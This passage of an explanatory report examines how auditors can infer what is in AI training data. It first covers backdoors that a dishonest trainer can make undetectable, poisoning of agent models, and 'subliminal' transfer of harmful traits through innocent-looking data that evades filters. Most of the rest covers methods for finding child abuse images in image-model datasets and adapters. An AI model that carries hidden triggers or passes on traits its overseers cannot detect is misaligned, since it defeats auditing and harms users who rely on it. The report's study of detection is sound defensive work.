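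Hiding a backdoor from an auditor who has the weights and all the training data is harder, and the proof covers only two simple types of model. The trainer uses honest data and the agreed training method, and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. To detect this, an auditor would have to solve problems that cryptographers believe no feasible computation can solve. For one type of model, the proof relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and for the other, on the difficulty of finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random network.

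These results prove that a dishonest trainer can build an undetectable backdoor, but they do not show that every real backdoor is undetectable. Unlike the trainer, someone who plants documents on the web controls neither the training code nor its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues write that poisoning strategies "likely fail to be undetectable", because earlier researchers had found statistical traces of them.

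A newer proof in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) supports this distinction. It covers attackers who can influence a model only by labelling its training examples, that is, by choosing which inputs to pair with the bad behaviour. If a model can learn the rule for recognising triggers from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot teach the model a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof.

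This offers only limited reassurance to an outside auditor, because the auditor has no examples of the trigger to learn from. Kaneko states that the proof covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

### From a backdoor to the training data

Finding a backdoor does not prove that anyone poisoned the training data. In Goldwasser's example, the backdoor comes from tampered random numbers and the training data is clean. A dishonest employee could also edit the weights directly, or whoever fine-tuned the model last could have added the behaviour. Some hidden behaviours need no attacker. Haselhorst and colleagues also applied their method to possible political censorship in Chinese models, and such censorship could be the developer's policy.

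In an experiment, researchers can establish whether poisoned samples caused a behaviour by training a second model without them. Hu and colleagues did this, and their clean models never issued the attacker's command, with or without the trigger. An outside auditor has no clean version of a commercial model to compare it with and cannot afford to train one.

A developer might let the auditor compare versions of the model saved at different stages of training. If the trigger already works before fine-tuning, the fine-tuning data cannot be the only source. But if it works only after fine-tuning, the poisoned samples may still be in the earlier data. In the agent experiments, the backdoor barely worked after the first stage of training and appeared only once clean fine-tuning had taught the model to act as an agent, so an auditor comparing the two versions would have wrongly blamed the fine-tuning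 data.

The best evidence from the model alone would be a recovered piece of the poison. If triggered output includes a long random string, such as an unusual web address, the model almost certainly learned it from training data, as with a leaked key, unless someone wrote it into the weights directly. Text that a scanner extracts is also useful, because the auditor can ask the developer to search the corpus for it. Finding matching documents would confirm that they were in the corpus, and their source might indicate whether an outsider planted them.

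### Traits that pass through innocent-looking data

Auditors may not be able to tell where a behaviour came from even if they can read the full corpus. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on them. The student's preference for owls rose substantially. The effect also appeared with other animals and with harmful tendencies, and when the teacher wrote code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers.

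Language models asked to look for the trait in the data did not detect it reliably, and the researchers saw no sign of it when they read many examples themselves. The trait seems to be carried by statistical patterns specific to one model, since it generally passed only between models built on the same base. The researchers also proved that if teacher and student start from identical weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher.

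How much this matters in practice is disputed. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect in open models depended on the size of the LoRA adapter and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the instructions before each conversation. One student model named the wolf as its favourite animal in 50 per cent of replies when the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13 per cent when the researchers left them out, against 9 per cent before any fine-tuning. The original study's most reliable results came from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so this explanation may not apply to those models. The traits in the original study were also simple, as Nature Asia notes in its summary of the 2026 *Nature* version.

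An accidental transfer may therefore be fragile, but an attacker could design a more robust one. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a deliberate variant that passes between different models and survived all 11 data-cleaning methods tested.

An auditor with the data and the weights can also try to trace a known trait back to the examples that caused it. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) used gradients to estimate how much each number sequence, and each token within it, had pushed a model towards naming a particular animal. In one model that preferred dogs, the top-ranked tenth of the tokens were enough to produce the full effect. The ranking was less accurate for elephants in the same model, and in another model ranking whole sequences was almost useless for two of the three animals. The auditor must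 also specify which trait to trace, so the method cannot discover an unexpected one.

The *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, suggests that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and their training data came from. If a developer's records show which model generated a dataset, an auditor can test that model for the trait directly, which may be much easier than finding it in a list of numbers.

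## Inferring what was in the data from outputs, weights and tokenizers

An auditor cannot see the effect of a hidden backdoor until somebody finds the trigger. When an image generator produces an abuse image, the behaviour is obvious, but it does not prove that the model trained on abuse images. Thorn points out that the model may only have combined things that it learned separately.

### What an abusive output implies about the data

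The best evidence comes from the experiment with children wearing glasses in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025). The team used two public collections of captioned pictures, CC3M with 2.3 million images and LAION-Face with 34.3 million. Its best filter for CC3M combined a model that answers questions about pictures with a search of the captions for words such as "toddler". It caught about 94 per cent of the pictures of children but wrongly flagged 35 per cent of the others. The best filter for LAION-Face would have taken an estimated 11,920 days to run, so the team used the CC3M filter there too, and it caught 87.3 per cent of the pictures of children.

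Filtering left about 9,800 pictures of children in CC3M and about 519,000 in LAION-Face. In CC3M, it cut their share of the data from about 7 per cent to 0.6 per cent. Yet the CC3M model needed 12 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of drawing a child wearing glasses, which means that about 22 per cent of attempts succeeded. The LAION-Face model needed nine. After fine-tuning on ordinary pictures of children, the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than models trained on unfiltered data.

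Filtering changed the apparent age of the children in the generated images. Raters judged them to be about seven and a half years old on average in images from the unfiltered models, and about 15 in images from the filtered models. An auditor with a single closed model could make little use of this, because detecting the change requires a second model trained on the unfiltered data.

Another of the team's experiments largely avoids the problem of the filter missing some pictures by using Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after the image model Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. The team could not get the model to draw the character by using its name or any of 20 descriptions. After the team fine-tuned it on pictures of Sprigatito, the model could draw the character and could also draw it wearing glasses, which it did in 87 of 100 attempts with the most successful setup. Probably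 few or none of the fine-tuning pictures showed Sprigatito wearing glasses.

A model can generate child sexual abuse images without having trained on any, if it has trained on pictures of children and on sexual images. An abusive output is therefore good evidence that the training data contained both kinds of image, as many large web collections do, but much weaker evidence that it contained abuse images. Suppose a model trained on abuse images had a 95 per cent chance of producing one under test, and a model trained only on the two separate kinds had an 80 per cent chance. An auditor who initially put the chance that the data contained abuse images at 50 per cent should raise it only to 54 per cent after seeing the model produce one.

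Those two percentages are invented, and the true ones are unknown. People of all ages wear glasses, so a model might combine glasses with a child more easily than it would combine sexual conduct with a child. Creţu and colleagues show that such combinations are possible, but not how readily a particular commercial model would produce the illegal one.

A model's failure to produce something can be evidence that its training data lacked it, if the subject is very broad. Creţu and colleagues cite a model that Alex Nichol's team at OpenAI trained on data without pictures of people. The team could not get it to draw people. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed the training images that an automated filter had rated most sexually explicit, but other researchers still got explicit images from the model. It would be even harder to rule out a few abuse images among billions this way.

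### The lawsuit over Grok's training data

A close reproduction of one particular photograph would be much stronger evidence of what was in the training data, because a model is unlikely to arrive at the same pose, room and lighting by combining other pictures. A lawsuit against xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, relies partly on a link between new images and known photographs.

A survivor of child sexual abuse, suing as Jane Doe, filed a proposed class action against xAI in San Jose federal court on 26 August 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images*. She alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse, that Grok then generated new abuse images of her, and that xAI used Grok-generated images as further training data. The suit appears to be the first publicly reported one to accuse xAI of training on CSAM, according to Tech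 Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026). Neither xAI nor its owner, SpaceX, responded to reporters' requests for comment.

The strongest public evidence concerns Grok's output. Photographs of Doe's abuse have circulated online for about 20 years, and child-protection organisations have hashes of them. According to the Irish Examiner's *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*, her lawyers said the Canadian Centre for Child Protection used these hashes to identify AI-generated abuse images of her on X, which belongs to the same company as Grok. The new images were not exact copies, so the Centre presumably used perceptual hashes or a similar comparison.

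If the identification is right, it connects the new images with the old photographs. Margaret Mabie, one of Doe's lawyers, emphasised that it proves the child in the pictures is real, which is often impossible to establish with AI-generated material. But it does not prove that Grok trained on the photographs, because someone could have uploaded one and asked Grok to alter it. The result would resemble the original even if the training data had never included it. Earlier lawsuits allege that Grok altered photographs in much this way, though those originals were not explicit.

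The complaint also argues that abuse images posted on X over the past year were probably in the training data, because xAI's terms of service treat anything posted there as training material, according to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos*. The terms make it plausible that xAI collected some of the images, but a company that can use every post may still filter them or train on only a selection.

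Other figures in the dispute do not establish what was in Grok's training data either. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok created more than 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026, of which at least 23,000 appeared to depict children. The estimate is evidence of what Grok could produce, often from photographs that users supplied. In a separate lawsuit, xAI said it had made more than 73,000 reports to NCMEC in 2026. The company therefore finds abuse material on its service, but the number of reports does not show whether it applied the same checks to its training data.

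To prove the claims about training, the plaintiff would probably need some of the following from xAI:

- The logs for the matching images, which would show whether a user had supplied a photograph. If Grok had produced a close copy from a written request alone, training would be the likeliest explanation.
- A comparison of the training corpus with the hashes of Doe's images, including any data that xAI has since deleted but still has records of.
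- Records showing which files went into which version of Grok, because a match in a store of collected data would prove only that xAI had the image.
- Records showing whether xAI selected Grok's own pictures for later training, and whether those included abuse images.

A court can order a company to hand over such records, but an outside auditor usually cannot. The plaintiff could also win without proving anything about training, however. She is seeking compensation and an order that would bar xAI from generating or possessing abuse material and require it to destroy what Grok has already created.

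In a different case, the plaintiffs have public data to work with. The law firm Lieff Cabraser amended its own class action against xAI in July 2026 to add Stability AI, alleging that the company's open-weight models were trained on CSAM. The developers of the first versions of Stable Diffusion used data from LAION-5B, a dataset of image links, some of which led to confirmed abuse images. The plaintiffs would still have to show that particular images were in the part of the dataset the developers used, and that the links still worked when the developers downloaded the images.

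### Screening adapters without producing an image

If outputs are weak evidence and trying to generate them may be a crime, an auditor who has the weights can examine the model's internal workings instead. Suriyakumar and colleagues' method, Gaussian probing, does this for LoRA adapters for image models. Unlike the gradient-based membership tests, it does not require the auditor to have any of the suspected training images.

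The method has four steps:

1. Add the adapter to the base model it was made for.
2. Feed the combined model random noise, which is what a diffusion model normally starts from, and let it remove the noise in 30 steps without a prompt. The software never converts the result into a picture.
3. Record the activity of chosen inner layers at each step, and average it over all the steps and many samples of noise. This gives a fingerprint of how the adapter changes the model.
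4. Give the fingerprint to a simple classifier that has learned from adapters whose type is known: ordinary, adult or CSAM.

In symbols, the fingerprint of an adapter *Δ* is

$$\Phi(\Delta) = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j)$$

where *ν*<sub>j</sub> is one of *m* samples of noise, *T* is the number of steps, and *H*<sup>(t)</sup> is the activity of the chosen layers at step *t*. Averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to any one sample of noise. What remains reflects the adapter's general effect, and an adapter made from one kind of picture should push the model consistently in one direction.

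The team tested the method on CSAM adapters for three base models and on around 1,000 ordinary and adult adapters from the sharing site CivitAI. The method detected every CSAM adapter. The table also gives the lowest recall that is reasonably consistent with each result.

| Base model | CSAM adapters | Detected | 95% lower bound on recall | Ordinary adapters wrongly flagged as CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
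| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 85% | under 1% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 34 | 92% | under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 96% | 4.2% |

The lower bounds come from a short calculation. If the true recall is *R*, the chance of detecting all *n* adapters is *R*<sup>n</sup>. The bound is the value of *R* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$R_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

A method that misses 15 per cent of such adapters would still have about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score on a test of 18.

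This assumes that the adapters are independent examples. The team withheld details of where they came from, for good reasons, so outsiders cannot check how many share a maker or training pictures. If the 18 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 amounted to only six independent examples, the lower bound would be about 61 per cent. Adapters that authorities already know about may also be easier to recognise than the rest.

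The CSAM adapters came from a different source than the others, so the classifier might have learned some difference between the sources, a problem similar to the one with old and new texts in membership inference. To gauge this risk, the team trained its own ordinary and adult adapters on several datasets. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, the fingerprints separated ordinary from adult adapters well but did little to distinguish datasets of the same type. For SDXL, they also carried some information about the particular dataset. These results are reassuring, but they do not rule out that the classifier relied on a difference between sources in the CSAM test.

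About 2 to 4 per cent of the adult adapters were also flagged as CSAM. Some of these flags may be correct, because nobody knows whether the adapters' makers had included abuse images in the training data. The higher rate of false alarms among ordinary FLUX.1-dev adapters may be due to the small number of noise samples. Security restrictions and the model's size limited the team to four per adapter, compared with 512 for the other models.

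Even a 1 per cent false positive rate would burden a large site. If 50 of 100,000 uploaded adapters specialised in CSAM, the site would get about 1,000 false alarms and at most 50 correct ones. Its staff could not settle a doubtful case by generating pictures, so they would have to refer it to an organisation authorised to investigate or rely on other evidence about the uploader.

### Reading the weights alone

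Gaussian probing still requires running the suspect model. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, found that only 21 per cent of 63,288 adapters on a large hosting site came with detailed training records. Uploaders can also falsify these records, which is a good reason to examine the weights themselves.

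An adapter changes a layer of the base model by adding a grid of numbers, *ΔW*, to the layer's weights. Mathematicians can split any such grid into simpler parts, in order of strength:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \cdots$$

Each part responds to a pattern *v* in the layer's input by adding a pattern *u* to its output, with strength *σ*. The method keeps only *u*₁, the strongest part's output pattern, from each selected layer and gives the combined list to a simple classifier. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, this list has 12,480 numbers, and calculating it does not need a specialised graphics processor. Making the whole adapter stronger or weaker changes *σ* but not *u*₁.

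Africa and colleagues trained and tested the method only on harmless adapters. In their closest substitute for detecting CSAM, the method sorted adapters by whether the faces they had learned to generate looked like children, youths or adults. It achieved an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.967 for Gaussian probing. On a wider test with seven subjects, such as birds and textures, Gaussian probing did slightly better (0.986 against 0.976). Combining the methods gave at least 0.993, so each seems to detect something that the other misses.

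The comparison may be unfair to Gaussian probing because Africa and colleagues recorded activity from only one part of the model, whereas Suriyakumar and colleagues got their best results on CSAM adapters by combining several layers. More importantly, only Gaussian probing has been tried on real CSAM adapters. Africa and colleagues caution that success on their harmless substitutes does not guarantee success on adapters that combine children with sexual content. A detector that recognises children's faces would also flag an adapter a parent had made from family photographs.

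In a test for false alarms, the age detector made no confident classification for any of 627 adapters with unrelated subjects, which implies a rate of such errors below about 0.5 per cent for similar adapters. It also recovered some information about age when an adapter revealed it only in response to a trigger, with an AUC of 0.96 for children but only 0.68 for youths.

An auditor cannot use either method to determine whether a base model's corpus contained a few abuse images. An adapter is small, and its maker usually trains it on a narrow set of pictures, so those pictures account for most of its effect. A base model learns from billions of pictures of all kinds. Africa and colleagues mixed pictures of faces into the training data of otherwise unrelated adapters. They could still detect the faces, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.88, when these pictures made up 5 to 10 per cent of the data. The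 confirmed abuse images in LAION-5B made up about 0.00002 per cent of its entries, a share nearly 300,000 times smaller than 5 per cent.

The classifiers also need examples to learn from. Authorised organisations can supply some adapters made by offenders. To build the same test for base models, researchers would need many large models trained on abuse images and many similar ones that were not. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave base models to future work, citing their size and the shortage of labelled examples as obstacles.

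### What a tokenizer's vocabulary records

Developers of language models often publish one thing made directly from their data: the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Its vocabulary is the list of all the tokens it can use. Most developers build it with a method called byte-pair encoding:

1. Start with a vocabulary of single bytes, the basic units in which computers store text.
2. Count every pair of neighbouring tokens in a large sample of text, and add the most common pair to the vocabulary as a new token.
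3. Replace that pair with the new token throughout the sample, and count again. Repeat until the vocabulary is large enough, which for recent OpenAI models means about 200,000 tokens.

The order in which tokens joined the list therefore records which strings were most common. In *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), Jonathan Hayase and colleagues used this order to estimate what kinds of text a developer had used. Suppose the sample consists of several categories, such as English, Chinese and computer code, in unknown shares *α*<sub>i</sub>. The auditor collects typical text from each category and counts how often each pair occurs in it. If the tokenizer's next merge was the pair *m*, then for every other pair *p*,

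$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c_i(m) \ge \sum_i \alpha_i\, c_i(p)$$

where *c*<sub>i</sub> is how common the pair is in category *i* after all the earlier merges. One such condition reveals little, but a vocabulary supplies a huge number of them, and a computer can search for the shares that fit them best.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose "th" occurs 9,000 times per million characters of English and 1,000 times per million of code, while a double space occurs 1,000 times per million in English and 20,000 in code. If the tokenizer merged the double space before "th", code must have made up at least about 30 per cent of the sample.

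Hayase and colleagues tested their method on tokenizers they had built from known mixtures of data, and it accurately recovered each category's share. They then estimated that 39 per cent of the data used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was non-English, and that about 60 per cent of the data used to train GPT-3.5's was code. An auditor could use the method to check a developer's general description of its sources. However, it can estimate shares only for categories of which the auditor has samples, so it could not measure material that the auditor had not thought of or could not lawfully hold.

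Individual tokens can also reveal what was in the training data. Chinese does not put spaces between words, so a whole phrase can become one token if it is common enough. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Qingjie Zhang et al., 2025) examined the vocabulary that GPT-4o shares with several other OpenAI models. More than 23 per cent of its Chinese tokens longer than two characters referred to pornography or online gambling. Spam sites repeat such phrases on enormous numbers of pages. The paper estimated from one token's position in the vocabulary that pages related to a single Japanese pornographic actress made up about 0.5 per cent of GPT-4o's training data.

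That estimate assumes that the tokenizer and the model were trained on the same data, but often they were not. Developers build the tokenizer first, sometimes from an early or less filtered sample. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins drew attention to strange tokens in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user who had posted constantly in a counting forum. The models behaved erratically when asked to repeat some of these tokens. The usual explanation is that the tokenizer's data included the forum, but the developers left most of it out of the models' training data.

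A model's vocabulary may come from another company. Meta built Llama 3's vocabulary by extending the one OpenAI used for GPT-3.5, so many of its tokens reflect OpenAI's choices. Developers of image models often reuse a ready-made component to process prompts, as Creţu and colleagues did, and auditors can learn nothing from its vocabulary about the pictures used to train the rest of the model.

An auditor with a model's weights can check whether the model learned a suspicious token. The model stores a list of numbers for each token and adjusts it during training, so the numbers for a token that never appeared in the training data tend to look different from the rest. *What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data* (2025) applied this idea to an open-weight OpenAI model and also asked GPT-5 about phrases from adult websites. GPT-5 recognised some of them, which suggests that it was trained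 on text containing those phrases. But the phrases could have come from articles about the odd vocabulary, which people had been discussing online since 2024.

A tokenizer's vocabulary does not reveal rare items in the training data. By a common rule of thumb, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the 200,000th most common string makes up about 4 in 10 million of the strings in a text. A trigger that appeared once in each of 250 poisoned documents, in a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, would be about 9,000 times rarer than that. OpenAI's recent tokenizers separate letters from digits before they count pairs, so most leaked access keys could not become tokens however often they appeared. Abuse images are not text, and their captions would have to be extremely common to appear in the vocabulary.

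An auditor who finds spam phrases in a vocabulary can still ask the developer which data it used to build the tokenizer, whether it filtered that data the same way as the training corpus, and how many documents in the final corpus contain the phrases. The developer can answer the last question with a simple text search.

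## Matching the corpus against lists of known abuse images

A developer can search a collection of pictures for known abuse images by comparing the pictures' hashes with a list of hashes of those images. The comparison uses the data itself, so it works whether or not the model memorised anything. It is difficult for an outside auditor because the developer holds the pictures and a child-protection organisation holds the list.

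### How matching works

Matching takes four steps:

1. Staff at an organisation that may lawfully hold abuse images confirm what a picture shows, compute its hash and add the hash to a list.
2. Someone with access to the corpus computes a hash of every picture in it, using the same software.
3. A program compares each of these hashes with the list and flags any picture whose hash is close enough to a listed one.
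4. People who may lawfully view the flagged pictures look at them and discard the false matches.

Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the most widely used software for this. According to *Do You See What I See?* (2022), it turns a picture grey, shrinks it to 400 by 400 pixels, applies a filter, divides the result into parts and takes measurements from them, which form a list of numbers. The program compares two pictures by calculating the distance between their lists. Facebook has published the code of a similar tool, PDQ.

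*Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) gives the rule for flagging a picture *x* formally. The program flags it if, for at least one hash *c* on the list *C*,

$$D(P(x), c) \le t$$

where *P*(*x*) is the picture's perceptual hash, *D* is the distance between two hashes and *t* is the threshold. Some perceptual hashes are strings of bits (zeros and ones), and the distance is then the number of bits that differ. Apple's NeuralHash, for example, has 96 bits.

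A higher threshold finds more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures. Suppose somebody compares 5.85 billion pictures with 16.2 million listed hashes of 96 bits each, and the hashes of unrelated pictures are as random as coin flips. The expected number of false matches is

$$5.85\times10^{9} \times 1.62\times10^{7} \times \frac{1}{2^{96}}\sum_{i=0}^{t}\binom{96}{i}$$

Suppose also that the collection contains three altered copies of a listed image, whose hashes differ from the original's by 3, 8 and 14 bits.

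| Threshold | Altered copies found | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 1 of 3 | 0.00008 |
| 10 bits | 2 of 3 | 15 |
| 15 bits | 3 of 3 | 191,000 |

Raising the matching threshold by five bits can turn a handful of false matches into a serious burden. Many innocent pictures resemble one another, so their hashes differ less than random bits would, and false matches would probably start at a lower threshold.

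Companies that scan their users' files usually choose a strict threshold. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) explains that this limits human review and intrusion on users' privacy. The privacy argument is weaker for pictures from the public web, so a looser threshold may suit a training corpus better, provided someone reviews the matches.

### Thiel's search of LAION-5B

The leading example is *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), by David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory. Thiel searched LAION-5B, the dataset used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. LAION, a German non-profit, had published the dataset as an index of links, captions and scores, without the pictures, so anyone who wants to train on it has to download the pictures from the links.

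Thiel described the work in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. It began around September 2023, after someone outside Stanford reported suspicious entries. A first sample of those entries produced no matches, so the team looked for a better way to choose what to check. Checking all 5.85 billion entries would have taken 37 years at the default limit of five queries a second on Microsoft's PhotoDNA service.

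The team settled on a combination of methods:

1. It started with entries that LAION's own software had scored as most likely to be "unsafe", meaning sexually explicit or otherwise unsuitable.
2. It sent the links to PhotoDNA, which fetched each picture and compared it with known abuse images. The researchers did not download or view the pictures themselves.
3. It passed the matching links to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff may view such images. They confirmed the real ones and rejected mistakes.
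4. It used the confirmed images to look for others. Each picture in the dataset had an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and pictures of similar things have similar embeddings. The team took the nearest neighbours of each confirmed image and sent those to PhotoDNA too.
5. It ran a classifier made by Thorn on pictures that PhotoDNA had not matched, and sent the highest-scoring ones to C3P.
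6. It compared exact fingerprints in the dataset with a list of cryptographic hashes from NCMEC, the US clearinghouse.

MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports the neighbour search results for one segment of the dataset, where 27 PhotoDNA matches led to 2,773 neighbours. Of these, 1,954 were still online, and 88 of those matched known abuse images. That is about one in 22, compared with one confirmed image in 5.8 million entries for the dataset as a whole. The 88 matches included only 43 different images, because some appeared up to eight times.

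The study found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). The other 2,218 were not necessarily false alarms, because C3P confirmed matches "where possible", according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

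Thiel called the result a significant undercount, for four reasons. The lists of known images are incomplete, and LAION's "unsafe" scores are not always accurate. Stanford also had no access to the original pictures that LAION had collected. Finally, about 30 per cent of the links the team checked no longer worked, although a developer who downloaded the pictures earlier might have received them. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what he had found, but called this a gut feeling.

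All of these steps depended on the public index. Thiel told Hendrix that his team could do the analysis only because the developers had been open about their training material. He suspected that closed models had the same problem to varying degrees, but no outsider could send the links from their training data to PhotoDNA.

### The cleaned dataset and a dispute over the count

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. To find the entries to remove, LAION (2024) used the pictures' cryptographic hashes, which had been stored since early 2023. Researchers had originally computed them to stop anyone from swapping a poisoned picture into the dataset. LAION compared these hashes with lists from its partners and removed 2,236 links without opening any of them.

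The number of matches depended heavily on the list:

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| Total reported by LAION | | 2,236 |

The three counts add up to more than 2,236, presumably because some entries were on more than one list. An auditor who had only the Internet Watch Foundation's list would have found less than 1 per cent of these entries. The two organisations' lists together account for at most 1,147, so at least 1,089 entries matched only the hashes from Thiel's study. This is probably because Thiel had also used perceptual hashes, nearest-neighbour search and a classifier, which can find resized copies and unlisted images that an exact hash would miss.

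The number of matches also depends on which categories of image the list covers. The Internet Watch Foundation first supplied 1.5 million hashes, which produced 11 matches. LAION found seven more after it asked for additional categories of image and for hashes of links.

The figure of 2,236 is an upper bound only for exact copies of images that the partners had listed by then. It does not refute claims of many thousands of abuse images, as LAION argues, because Thiel's guess also covered altered and unlisted ones. LAION adds that about 1,228 of the links were probably dead, so fewer led to an abuse image. This holds for someone who downloads the dataset today, but not for a model whose developer downloaded it while the links still worked.

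LAION's results support Thiel's decision to start with the "unsafe" scores. LAION reports that the overwhelming majority of matches scored above 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. A search that checked only high scores would still miss some abuse images, since Thiel also supplied hashes for 92 samples that scored below 0.95.

Publishing a cleaned index can reveal which links were removed. If LAION had deleted only the 2,236 links, anyone could have compared the old and new versions to get a list of links to abuse images. Thiel had thought this risk might make the dataset impossible to clean. LAION instead deleted about 65 million entries from one version and 176 million from another, most of them because they had high "unsafe" scores, which hid the few illegal entries among the rest.

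### Abuse images in a dataset for nudity detectors

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) later checked NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 pictures that researchers use to build software for detecting nudity. In *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* (2025), C3P reported nearly 680 images of minors that it knew or suspected were abusive or otherwise harmful. More than 120 showed victims whom the authorities had identified or already knew.

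That is about one picture in 1,000, thousands of times the confirmed rate in LAION-5B, which is unsurprising because the collection came partly from pornography sites. At this rate, a random sample of about 3,100 pictures would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one abuse image. Few organisations could lawfully have searched the dataset for such images, although anyone could have downloaded it since June 2019.

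C3P could do the whole check itself because it had the list of known abuse images, could obtain the images in the dataset and was allowed to view the matches. It used image matching and manual review but did not search for abuse images it had not seen before, so its count of 680 is also a minimum.

C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited or used the dataset, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the dataset's images and 29 had used the classifier. An auditor who checks only a developer's main corpus could therefore miss abuse images in the data used to train the filter that cleaned that corpus.

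### Amazon's million reports

The public knows only what developers choose to report about closed corpora, and Amazon has reported far more than anyone else. Amazon (2026) told Senator Charles Grassley in April that its reviewers had confirmed only 4,376 of the 1.1 million items it flagged in 2025, and that it had retracted the other reports.

Amazon had filed about 250 reports for each real image. At ten seconds each, reviewing all the flagged items would have taken one person about 3,000 hours. That is a lot of distressing work, but a company of Amazon's size could have done it. Amazon reviewed the items only after filing the reports.

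For several months, outsiders misunderstood the reports. NCMEC's reporting form has a single checkbox marked "Generative AI", and Amazon ticked it for 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025. In July of that year, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in those six months, up from 67,000 in all of 2024, and presented this as a surge in AI-generated abuse images. Other journalists and a press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim.

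None of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images. They concerned files that Amazon's software had flagged as hash matches with photographs of real victims. Pfefferkorn calculated that at least 78 per cent of the reports marked "Generative AI" in that period involved no AI-generated material. The New York Times corrected its article a day later, but Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that the correction mentioned only AI-generated material and attempts to create it, not the scanning of training data.

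The reports were also useless to investigators. The Star reported that Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's CyberTipline, told Bloomberg they contained almost nothing about where an image came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. Without a source, NCMEC cannot ask a website to remove the image, and the police have no lead to an offender or to a child in danger. NCMEC later told Pfefferkorn that the reports included neither the file nor its hash.

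Amazon now has people review matches from the public web before it reports them, and its reports include source addresses, file names and the files themselves, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

No outsider has checked the scan, and its recall is unknown, so the case is weak evidence about what remained in the corpus afterwards. Amazon has added filters that it says substantially reduce false positives. Such filters can also discard real matches, and Amazon gave no figure for how often this happens.

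Other developers have disclosed less. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that their scans of training data had found possible CSAM, which they reported to NCMEC. Meta would not comment on whether it had found any. Anthropic said it had not reported any such material from its training data.

McNulty said that companies other than Amazon had sent very few AI-related reports, and that those reports had enough detail for the police to act on. To interpret those numbers, an outsider would need to know how many items each company had scanned, which lists it had used and what threshold it had applied. The companies' statements to Bloomberg included none of this.

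### Who holds the list, the corpus and the result

When a developer scans its own data, the public has to take its word for the result. In hash-matching escrow, a trusted party or a protocol compares the corpus with the list without revealing the list to the developer or the corpus to the list's owner. The table compares the two forms of escrow with the simpler arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who handles the list | Who handles the corpus | Who learns of a match |
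|---|---|---|---|
| The developer scans its own data | The developer or its software supplier | The developer | The developer |
| The list's owner scans the data | The list's owner | The list's owner | The list's owner |
| A neutral custodian compares hashes | The custodian | The developer, who sends hashes | The custodian, who tells the others |
| Private set intersection | The list's owner | The developer | Whoever the protocol provides for |

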